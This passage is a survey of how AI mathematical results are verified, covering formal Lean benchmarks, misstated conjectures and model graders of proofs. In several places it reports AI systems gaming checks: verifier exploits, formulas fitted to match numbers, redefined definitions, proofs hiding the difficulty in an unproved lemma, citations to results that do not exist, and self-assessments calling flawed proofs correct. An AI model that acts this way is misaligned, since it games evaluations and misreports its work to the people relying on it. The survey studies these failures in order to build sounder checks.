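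Epoch judges research value when it selects the problems, and it has sometimes revised that judgment. In March 2026 it removed one problem because no solution would be publishable in its own right, and in July it removed another because it was not notable enough. Epoch also has to decide who deserves credit, which a verifier cannot establish from the object. In August it marked one problem as solved by humans because the team that solved it could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

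Epoch sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer that tested many attempts might find flaws in the verifiers, as AlphaEvolve's searches did in scoring programs.

### HorizonMath and the twenty-digit match

HorizonMath, a benchmark from another group, also uses problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom count 101 problems in it. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 113 problems, including ten with known solutions that are used for calibration. Anyone can download the checking code.

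The code checks answers in one of three ways. If the problem is to improve a published bound, the construction must be valid and better than the bound. If the problem is to find an object that may not exist, such as three mutually orthogonal 10 × 10 Latin squares, the code tests every required property. Most problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. The code accepts a formula if its value matches a reference value to 20 digits, or to every available digit if the reference has fewer than 20.

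One such number comes from an integral in a physics calculation and is about 1.77425. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(\tfrac14)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(\tfrac34)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula matched the reference to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation of it.

An unrelated formula is very unlikely to match the number to 20 digits by coincidence. The greater danger is a formula constructed to match. A fraction with about eleven digits above and below the line can usually reproduce any given number of this size to 20 digits without explaining where the number comes from. A program that just evaluates the integral would also match. The benchmark therefore uses a language model to check how each answer obtains its value and to look for forbidden operations such as numerical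 integration and hard-coded constants. The prompt also shows the system no more than five significant figures of the number, to discourage fitting.

This second check makes a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting solved 13 problems, but the language-model checker rejected 16 of its answers that had passed the numerical test. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the checker rejected 50 such answers. Ordinary code does most of the marking, but the result still depends on a language model's judgment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker may miss subtle loopholes and reject valid but unusual answers. Six of the 13 solved problems had been open, and experts in the relevant fields verified those six answers.

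### Sixty-eight conjectures and one kind of answer

Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so they do not fit either of these benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation. This allows general conjectures, and a task is still solvable if its conjecture is false. A task is unsolvable only if the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

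Bloom, who maintains the Erdős Problems database, chose the conjectures from 652 problems that were open at the time. He had previously criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, since many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. This time he looked for the most difficult and interesting problems, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each. Bloom calls the selection personal. Seven of the problems, for example, concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two elements are different.

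Five models each attempted every conjecture once. An attempt ended when the model had an accepted proof, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

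Astra's attempts could actually cost more than $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards and did not count a third conjecture, #1, because its disproof had cost $405. They also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which brought the total number of conjectures it resolved to five.

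| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If all subsets of *n* positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed multiple of 2<sup>*n*</sup>? | No | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| #74 | However slowly *f* grows, can a graph need infinitely many colours if removing at most *f*(*n*) edges makes any *n*-vertex part two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
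| #126 | Take *n* numbers and multiply all their pairwise sums. Must the number of different primes dividing the product grow faster than log *n*? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| #548 | Must a graph with *n* vertices and at least (*k* − 1)*n*/2 + 1 edges contain every tree with *k* + 1 vertices, for *n* > *k*? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Forbidding a bipartite graph limits the edges of an *n*-vertex graph to roughly a power of *n*. Can that power be any fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

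A score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than another model. If two equally able models had two successes between them in 136 attempts, the chance that both were Astra's would be about one in four. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra resolved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both. But Astra's record on #548 and #571 shows that a model may be able to resolve a problem it has failed on once. Astra also completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and resolved none of them.

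### What an accepted proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof and the checking software works, the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom permit only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which ordinary mathematics uses freely. The first, propositional extensionality, treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second makes objects equal when they are grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same number. The third, the axiom of choice, allows picking an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule for picking it.

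Scoring gives systems an incentive to get round the check. For example, a submission could redefine "prime" to mean "odd" and then prove a statement that looks exactly like the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. To prevent this, the benchmark uses Comparator, a proof checker maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submission's statement, and every definition it depends on, to match a trusted copy. It rejects extra axioms, including the placeholder for a missing proof. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, since a submission can switch off kernel checking when it first compiles.

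The axiom rule also forbids `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a computation by running compiled code. It is fast, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and there are known ways to subvert the tactic. Without `native_decide`, large calculations must run in the kernel, which is much slower. Comparing the rows of the 668 × 668 grid takes about 149 million multiplications, which a verifier can do easily but which would be a heavy computation for the kernel unless the submission uses a shorter argument.

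The user still has to trust Comparator, the kernel and the sandbox in which the check runs. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 200 mathematical problems with Lean statements, of which 110 had been solved during 2026 and 90 were still open. When they adapted Comparator to a newer version of Lean, they had to add a fix to stop one of Comparator's own test attacks from succeeding. They accept a proof only if Comparator and a second, independent checker both accept it. This protects against a fault in either program, but not against a fault in the kernel or an error in the statement.

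An accepted proof does not show that the system discovered the argument, because Lean also accepts copied proofs. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 problems that already had solutions. Without access to the web or the literature, no agent solved more than seven. With live web access, one solved 27, but 167 of the 181 successes across all the web runs came from attempts that had fetched a page with the solution. On Erdős problem #152, agents failed in all 28 attempts without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it. In all 11, they had opened the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to a Lean proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* guards against copying by using open problems and cutting off the internet, but cautions that an original proof may still contain no significant new idea.

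The guarantee also covers only the statement, not everything a reader could learn from the proof. For #74, the Lean proof establishes only that some slowly growing limit *f* forces the graph to be colourable with a few colours. The underlying argument appears to work for a specific *f*, roughly log *n* / log log *n*, but the formal proof does not establish this. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions and describes them as placeholders until experts write full papers.

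### Vaught's conjecture and the continuum hypothesis

The Lean kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so the main remaining risk is that the statement doesn't match the intended problem. For example, when Yao and colleagues reviewed candidates for their benchmark, they dropped Vaught's conjecture, an open problem in logic, because their source stated it in a form that follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis.

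In logic, a theory is a set of axioms, and a model of the theory is any structure that satisfies them. A model is countable if its elements can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Vaught's conjecture is about how many countable models a theory can have, counting models with the same structure as one. The axioms for an ordering with no first or last element, and with another element between any two, have exactly one countable model, the ordering of the fractions. Other theories have infinitely many. Under the usual conditions on the theory, the number can't exceed 2<sup>ℵ₀</sup>, the number of real numbers. The conjecture in its cardinal form, which mentions only sizes, is that the number is either at most ℵ₀, the number of whole numbers, or exactly 2<sup>ℵ₀</sup>.

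If the continuum hypothesis is true, no size lies strictly between ℵ₀ and 2<sup>ℵ₀</sup>. The cardinal form then holds automatically, as it would for any collection with at most 2<sup>ℵ₀</sup> members, whether or not they are models. Logicians therefore often use a stronger version that the continuum hypothesis does not make trivial. In this version, a theory with more than ℵ₀ countable models must have a *perfect set* of them, roughly a family of different models that varies continuously with a real number.

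In a benchmark, the cardinal form would cause false rejections. Lean's axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Suppose an AI system found a theory whose countable models number exactly ℵ₁, the next size above ℵ₀, with no perfect set among them. Logicians would regard the conjecture as refuted. But the theory contradicts the cardinal form only if ℵ₁ is smaller than 2<sup>ℵ₀</sup>, meaning that the continuum hypothesis is false, which nobody can prove in Lean. The system could not produce an acceptable disproof, and the benchmark would record a failure. A proof of the stronger version, however, would also prove the cardinal form. The formal problem could therefore have been proved but never disproved, even though the intended problem could be proved or disproved.

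### Three meanings of "density"

Google DeepMind found errors in the other direction, where the formal statement was easier than the intended one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which a language model drafts a Lean proof with gaps, compiles it and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. The full version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof. Lean gives no partial credit for an unfinished proof, so a cheaper language model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system concentrates on the higher-ranked ones. The rankings don't affect which proofs are accepted, so a bad ranking wastes effort but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

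The team ran the system on 353 statements from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems in Lean, and it proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine initially went wrong because of the word "density", which describes what proportion of the whole numbers a set contains. The *natural* density is the limit of the proportion among the numbers up to *N*, as *N* grows, but some sets have no such limit. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 11 of the first 99 numbers, or one-ninth, but 111 of the first 199, which is close to five-ninths, and the proportion keeps swinging between these values. The *lower* density of this set is one-ninth and its *upper* density is five-ninths.

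Part (i) of Erdős problem #741 asks whether a set *A* whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The answer depends on which kind of density is meant. The formal statement used natural density, and the system disproved it. Under that reading, a split can fail just because the proportions don't converge. The team changed the statement to upper density, and the system proved it. Adamczewski and Bloom say the version with lower density is still open. In problem #125, the team changed natural density to lower density, and the system resolved the corrected statement too.

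Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine accepted statements belong to seven Erdős problems and that the system unambiguously resolved four of these. They regard #741 as solved subject to the interpretation of density. Problem #12 is still open because the system settled only two of its three parts, and #138 is open because the system proved only a variant. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts confirm that each Lean statement faithfully captured the original conjecture, and their table marks the variants. The counts differ because a list of formal statements splits problems into parts and versions, so its total depends on how finely the problems are split.

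Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green is to determine whether two collections of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex version. The team stated the counterexample in Lean, and the system proved that it works.

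### How misstatements come to light

Tsoukalas and colleagues also used a language model to translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large reference work on number sequences, into Lean. Some translations were likely to contain errors, so before the system attempted a conjecture, it had to prove *test lemmas* showing that the formal definition produced the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. If a translation started counting at 0 instead of 1, for instance, the terms would not match. The system then proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

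Test lemmas check the definition of the sequence but not the conjecture about it, so a translation could pass every test and still state a weaker claim. The manual review was needed to catch such errors.

An error that makes a statement too easy is more likely to be noticed than one that makes it too hard, because an AI system will probably solve the easy statement and people will then examine it closely. Misstatements can therefore be far more common among accepted results than in the benchmark as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the statements contain an error that makes them easy, and that the system solves all of these and 3% of the sound ones. About a quarter of the accepted results would then answer the wrong question. If the system solved only 0.3% of the sound statements, the share would be about three-quarters. Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning when both of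 their checkers accept a proof for a problem listed as open. They treat an error in the statement as the more likely explanation and review the statement before anyone claims a discovery.

An error that makes a true conjecture unprovable may never be noticed, because the faulty statement looks like a hard problem. Someone therefore has to compare the statement with its source before the test begins. Bloom did this himself for the 18 conjectures that an automatic pipeline had translated for *FrontierMath Erdős*. The other 50 statements came from Formal Conjectures, and where the library had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that best represented it. Yao and colleagues assigned two AI reviewers to each of their 200 statements. One compared the statement with the source clause by clause, and the other looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After repairs,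 both reviewers passed 139 statements without reservation, and at least one noted a minor problem with each of the other 61. Looking for loopholes adds to what a simple comparison checks, but both reviewers are language models and may overlook the same subtle error. Bloom's judgement is stronger evidence, though it comes from one person.

### Correct arguments that fail the Lean rule

The Lean rule excludes some problems, because Adamczewski and Bloom could include a conjecture only if they could state it with mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Conjectures in number theory and combinatorics, the main subjects of Erdős's problems, often need only whole numbers, sets and graphs. A conjecture in a field that mathlib hardly covers may need many new definitions that build on one another, and a mistake in any of them can make the formal statement differ from the intended one.

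The rule also fails a system that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it, perhaps because the argument is long or relies on a standard theorem missing from mathlib. A human author would cite the theorem, but the system has to prove it in Lean within the same $300, and this may cost more than the new argument. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

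*LeanMarathon* (2026) shows how much work formalizing a proof can take. Its system received two research papers on Erdős problems and produced Lean proofs of all seven target theorems, in about 27,000 lines of code. *LeanMarathon* also tested Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent the researchers could obtain, and it failed on both papers after tens of hours. If Aristotle had discovered these proofs and had the same difficulty writing them in Lean, it would have received no credit on a Lean benchmark.

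The same strictness is useful when an argument is incomplete. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their system's best drafts for a sample of problems it had failed to solve. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other drafts it left a lemma unproved and claimed that the result was well established, but the team found that the cited results did not exist. A reader of a prose proof might accept such a citation. Lean rejects the proof until the gap is filled, even if the only gap is a genuine theorem that nobody has yet added to mathlib.

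The Lean rule gives no credit for partial progress that mathematicians would value. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Mathematicians would often consider this the definitive result on the original conjecture, since it would explain why nobody had proved it. The benchmark would score it as a failure because it neither proves nor refutes the statement.

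## Model graders compared with expert markers

Model graders can judge prose proofs, which Lean benchmarks cannot accept. Researchers test these graders on proofs that experts have already marked. The most important measures are how often a grader accepts incorrect proofs and how often it rejects correct ones. Published results often average these two rates or report a correlation instead, and either practice can make a grader look more reliable than it is.

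### What the grader sees

A model grader receives a problem, a proof and a *rubric*, or set of marking instructions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini 2.5 Pro model for problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its rubric allows four scores: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for a sound proof with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress of a kind listed in the problem's marking guidelines, and 0 for anything else.

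This grader also receives those guidelines and a correct reference solution. A reference solution helps most when there is a final answer to compare. In a separate test on problems with short answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted one of 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of 525 right ones. A proof has no such answer to match, and a system can state the right theorem but prove it badly. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a second language model compared the paper's results with published answers, and the paper describes those grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs.

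A reference solution can also lead a model grader to mark down a proof that takes a different route. One geometry solution in the DeepMind study used a new approach, but its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition. With the condition restored, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works. The expert gave the solution 6 out of 7, while the model grader rejected the argument as fundamentally flawed and gave it 0.

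Some graders return one mark for the whole proof, and others return a verdict on each step. A developer can run the same grader many times and combine the results, for example by taking a majority vote or accepting a proof only if it passes every run.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model both to write proofs and to mark them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample.

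They then trained the grader by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher reward. If the expert's mark is *s* and the grader's is *s*′, the reward for the mark is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

The grader receives a reward of 1 if it agrees with the expert, 0.5 if it is one level off, and 0 if it confuses a complete proof with a worthless one. Training multiplies this score by a format reward, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

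This reward has a loophole, because the grader can give the right mark for the wrong reason. Suppose that a proof depends on a false lemma, and the grader overlooks it but invents an error somewhere else. It gives the proof 0, the expert also gave it 0, and the grader earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to read the grader's analysis and judge whether the errors it names are real and justify the mark. Mathematicians provided the training examples by rating analyses on the same three-level scale. The grader's reward became

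$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating. An invented error can now cost the grader its whole reward.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had just been trained to score highly with it, so ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

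The grader's marks then served as rewards for the proof writer. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tends to call the proof correct, even when a separate grader easily finds the flaws. They made the writer add an assessment *Z* to each proof *Y* and rewarded both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

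Here *R*<sub>Y</sub> = *s* is the grader's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the writer gives itself, and *R*<sub>meta</sub>(*Z*) rates the writer's analysis. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer claims it is complete, but up to 0.24 if the writer identifies what is wrong with it. The writer therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, provided the grader notices the error. Because *s* comes from the grader and not from an expert, a flawed proof can earn full marks if the grader misses the flaw.

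As training went on, the grader also produced some of its own training examples. It analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported error several times and took a majority vote. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark passed this check, the proof received that mark. If no reported error was confirmed, the proof received 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert marking entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts. But if every analysis misses an error, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next version of the grader learns to accept proofs like it.

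### Sixty-four readings of one proof

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and marks each one 64 times. It revises the proofs with the best average marks, using objections from some of the readings, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 readings. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has a similar rule for Nemotron, another language model, under which a proof needs at least 60 usable marks out of 64, all of them full marks.

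Requiring unanimity works well against flaws that the grader sometimes detects. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the proof passes all 64 readings with probability 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 4%. If the chance is 1%, the proof passes 53% of the time. If the grader never detects that kind of flaw, the proof always passes. The rule also means that a grader that raises a false objection in 1% of readings will reject a correct proof 47% of the time, although the search can then revise the proof and try again.

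Mathematicians marked DeepSeekMath-V2's best final proof for each problem in three competitions. They found that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but only four of the 24 problems lacked a complete proof, so the model had few chances to wrongly accept a flawed one.

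Shao and colleagues also compared the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, and it did better in every category. Their own grader marked the comparison, which favours the model because it was trained on that grader's marks. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, an internal grader decides when to stop and which proof to return, and a separate jury of models scores that proof. If the jury's marks are close, the lowest counts. Otherwise the judges mark again after seeing one another's assessments, and the lowest of the new marks counts. This makes the test fairer, though the final marks still come from models.

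### One thousand proofs with expert marks

IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues published with their grader, tests models on grading 1,000 AI-written solutions to 30 hard competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, and the benchmark groups these marks into four categories of roughly equal size: correct (7), almost correct (4–6), partial (1–3) and incorrect (0). The model receives only the problem and the solution and must choose a category.

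OpenAI's o3 matched the expert's choice most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% expected from random guessing. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO matched the expert 50.2% of the time but had the smallest average error, 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 marks out of 7.

These figures don't measure how often a model accepts a flawed solution, because a model also loses accuracy when it calls a partial solution incorrect, even though it is right to reject that solution. DeepMind's own grader marked 840 solutions to a related set of problems with the help of reference solutions. It most often confused partial solutions with incorrect ones, but it also tended to give marks that were too high, and some of its mistakes were serious.

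One problem asked for a proof that

$$x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2 \ge xyzt$$

for positive numbers with 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) ≥ *xyzt*. The solution combined this condition with a standard inequality, *x* + *y* + *z* + *t* ≥ 4(*xyzt*)<sup>1/4</sup>, and concluded that 8(*xyzt*)<sup>1/4</sup> ≥ *xyzt*. Both facts say only that the sum is large, so they cannot be chained together in this way. For example, *x* = 100 and *y* = *z* = *t* = 1 satisfies the condition, since 206 ≥ 100, but the conclusion would require about 25 to be at least 100. The expert gave the solution 0. The model grader repeated the faulty substitution in its own analysis and approved it.

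### A correlation of 0.96

Luong and colleagues also compared the same DeepMind grader's average mark for each of 14 AI systems with the experts' average, and the two agreed closely. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones, where 1 would mean that the averages lay exactly on a rising straight line. Among 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the harder problems. Luong and colleagues say these results look much better than the accuracies on IMO-GradingBench because the grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines, and because averaging over 30 problems cancels much of the error in individual marks.

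Averaging can also conceal errors that don't cancel. Let *p* be the share of a system's proofs that are correct, and suppose that a grader accepts a share *a* of correct proofs and *b* of wrong ones. The share it accepts overall is

$$pa + (1-p)b = b + (a-b)p,$$

which is a straight line in *p*. If *a* and *b* are the same for every system and *a* is larger than *b*, then the correlation between accepted and correct shares is 1, apart from chance variation. It does not matter how bad the grader is.

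For instance, let *a* be 80% and *b* be 20%, so that one verdict in five is wrong.

| Share of a system's proofs that are correct | Share the grader accepts | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |

The grader ranks the three systems correctly, but five out of six proofs that it accepts from the weakest one are wrong.

A high correlation between individual marks can also hide errors in deciding which proofs to accept. Suppose there are equal numbers of proofs worth 7, 6, 1 and 0, and a grader agrees with the expert except that it raises every 6 to a 7. The correlation is 0.99, but if only a 7 counts as acceptance, half of the proofs the grader accepts contain errors. So although correlation is a reasonable guide to whether a grader can rank AI systems, it is a poor guide to whether the grader can decide on a single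 proof. Luong and colleagues used expert marks for their main results on proofs and recommend that people check individual grades.

### Marking every step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, asked graders to judge each step of a solution. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, containing 1,860 steps, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Markers, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, judged the steps using the official solutions, and reviewers then checked their marks in three further rounds. The work took over 500 hours. A step failed if it was wrong, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps passed, and only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

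Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders and reported two averages for each. If *t* is the share of correct steps that a grader accepts and *u* is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, these are

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t+u}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2tu}{t+u}.$$

Twice the first average is *t* + *u*, and the product of the two averages is *tu*, so together they determine both rates, but not which is which. Pandit and colleagues found that graders usually err by being too generous, so the table below is calculated from their averages on that assumption.

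| Grader | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, open-weight) | 5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 86% |

GPT-4.1 accepted almost every step, so it rejected very few correct ones but would have been useless as a filter. The mistakes graders missed were often gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but showed it only at a single point. A mid-sized grader from ByteDance passed the step without mentioning the gap.

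If a grader accepts a solution only when it accepts every step, the same calculation for GPT-5 gives error rates of about 6% and 14%. It is unclear which is the rate of false acceptance, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a correct solution. If GPT-5 had these rates on a batch in which 5% of the proofs were correct, most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. Its precision would be about 41% if it falsely accepted 6% of wrong proofs and 26% if it falsely accepted 14%.

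Pandit and colleagues ran a small OpenAI model with little reasoning time and found that a majority vote over up to 16 of its verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict. Giving the same model more time to reason raised its balanced F1 from 60 to 71. They suggest that a grader has to follow the steps in order, so one careful reading is more useful than many quick ones.

All the models in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. The best current models should do better, though the 2026 test on olympiad proofs still showed a gap between leading models and expert markers.

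### First Proof: ten lemmas from current research

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own work, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Unlike competition problems, these had no published solutions when AI systems attempted them. The human proofs were at most five pages long. Anyone could attempt the problems, and the organisers did not grade the attempts.

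The results of this first batch therefore depend on reviews that the organisers did not control. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that reviewers judged OpenAI's solutions correct for about five of the ten problems. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, though some assessors may have disagreed about individual proofs. The two totals also measure different things. OpenAI explains in *First Proof submissions* that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation would require. Choosing the best attempt is a form of evaluation, so OpenAI's total reflects human judgement as well as the model's ability.

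The organisers ran the second batch themselves in June 2026. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Four systems produced 39 solutions. The organisers gave each solution an animal name to hide which system had written it, and at least two referees gave it one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreement is about style.
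- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that the author could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw needs significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two others received at least one that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports the results of one of the four systems. The referees passed six of its solutions, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two. The system submitted nothing for the tenth problem because of repeated timeouts.

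Some referees were unsure how to separate the categories. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to choose minor revisions only if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error without further review. They also said that a correct, comprehensible proof should not receive a verdict lower than minor revisions because of bad writing or citation. The same verdict could therefore mean a small mathematical error or a correct proof with poor citations. A chart in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* separates the two reasons and shows each referee's grade. The editors had to combine these grades into one verdict per solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best system's total at "six or seven", which suggests how much a borderline case can affect a total.

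The referees complained that solutions glossed over the hardest steps, and graders missed similar gaps in Hard2Verify. A grader that accepts an unsupported claim because it sounds standard would pass many of the proofs the referees sent back.

For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Each system had 24 hours and a single attempt at the set of ten problems.

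| System in the third batch | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (using Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege submitted no solution for five of the problems and received zero for each. Since marks can go below zero, declining can be better than submitting a bad proof. It also lets an outsider compare a system's own decision to accept a proof with the referees' verdict, which is impossible if the system answers every problem. Three of the five solutions Siege submitted were correct, but five is too few to estimate its precision.

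### From competition proofs to research proofs

Results on competition problems may not carry over to research. Competition proofs are short (solutions in Hard2Verify averaged about nine steps) and use mathematics that a strong student knows. The problems also already have correct solutions. An open problem has no reference solution, and judging an attempt may require knowledge of a specialised field.

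DeepSeek's rubric may not carry over to research proofs either. Under it, a solution that cites a result without proving it cannot receive full marks. This makes sense in a competition, but research papers routinely rely on earlier theorems, and First Proof asked its human authors for accurate references to the literature. A grader that enforced DeepSeek's rule would reject most correct research proofs. Without the rule, the grader has to check whether each cited theorem exists, is stated correctly and applies in the case at hand.

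Tests on research-level proofs have been small so far. The test of the step-by-step grader described earlier used only 21 proofs. Liu reports a single case from number theory in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error in a manuscript in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, which Liu calls one of "our systems", then found an error using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another checks whether they are real, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. The case shows that several strong models can miss a real error even after reading a proof repeatedly, but it doesn't establish how often OSVerify succeeds, because its developers chose the example.

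Expert marks are not perfectly reliable either. First Proof's 30 referees wrote two or three reports on each of 39 solutions, about three per referee, mostly during a two-day meeting, and a solution could run to 12 pages. Luong and colleagues point out that even in competitions, markers have to decide how much detail is enough. If experts mismark 5% of the proofs in a test, a perfect grader will appear 95% accurate, and a grader that shares the experts' oversights will appear more accurate than that. This hardly affects how to interpret a score of 54%, but it will matter more as graders improve. When a grader and an expert disagree, a second expert could examine the objection. Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so this would take much less time than marking the whole proof again.

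## Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems: accepted, correct and new

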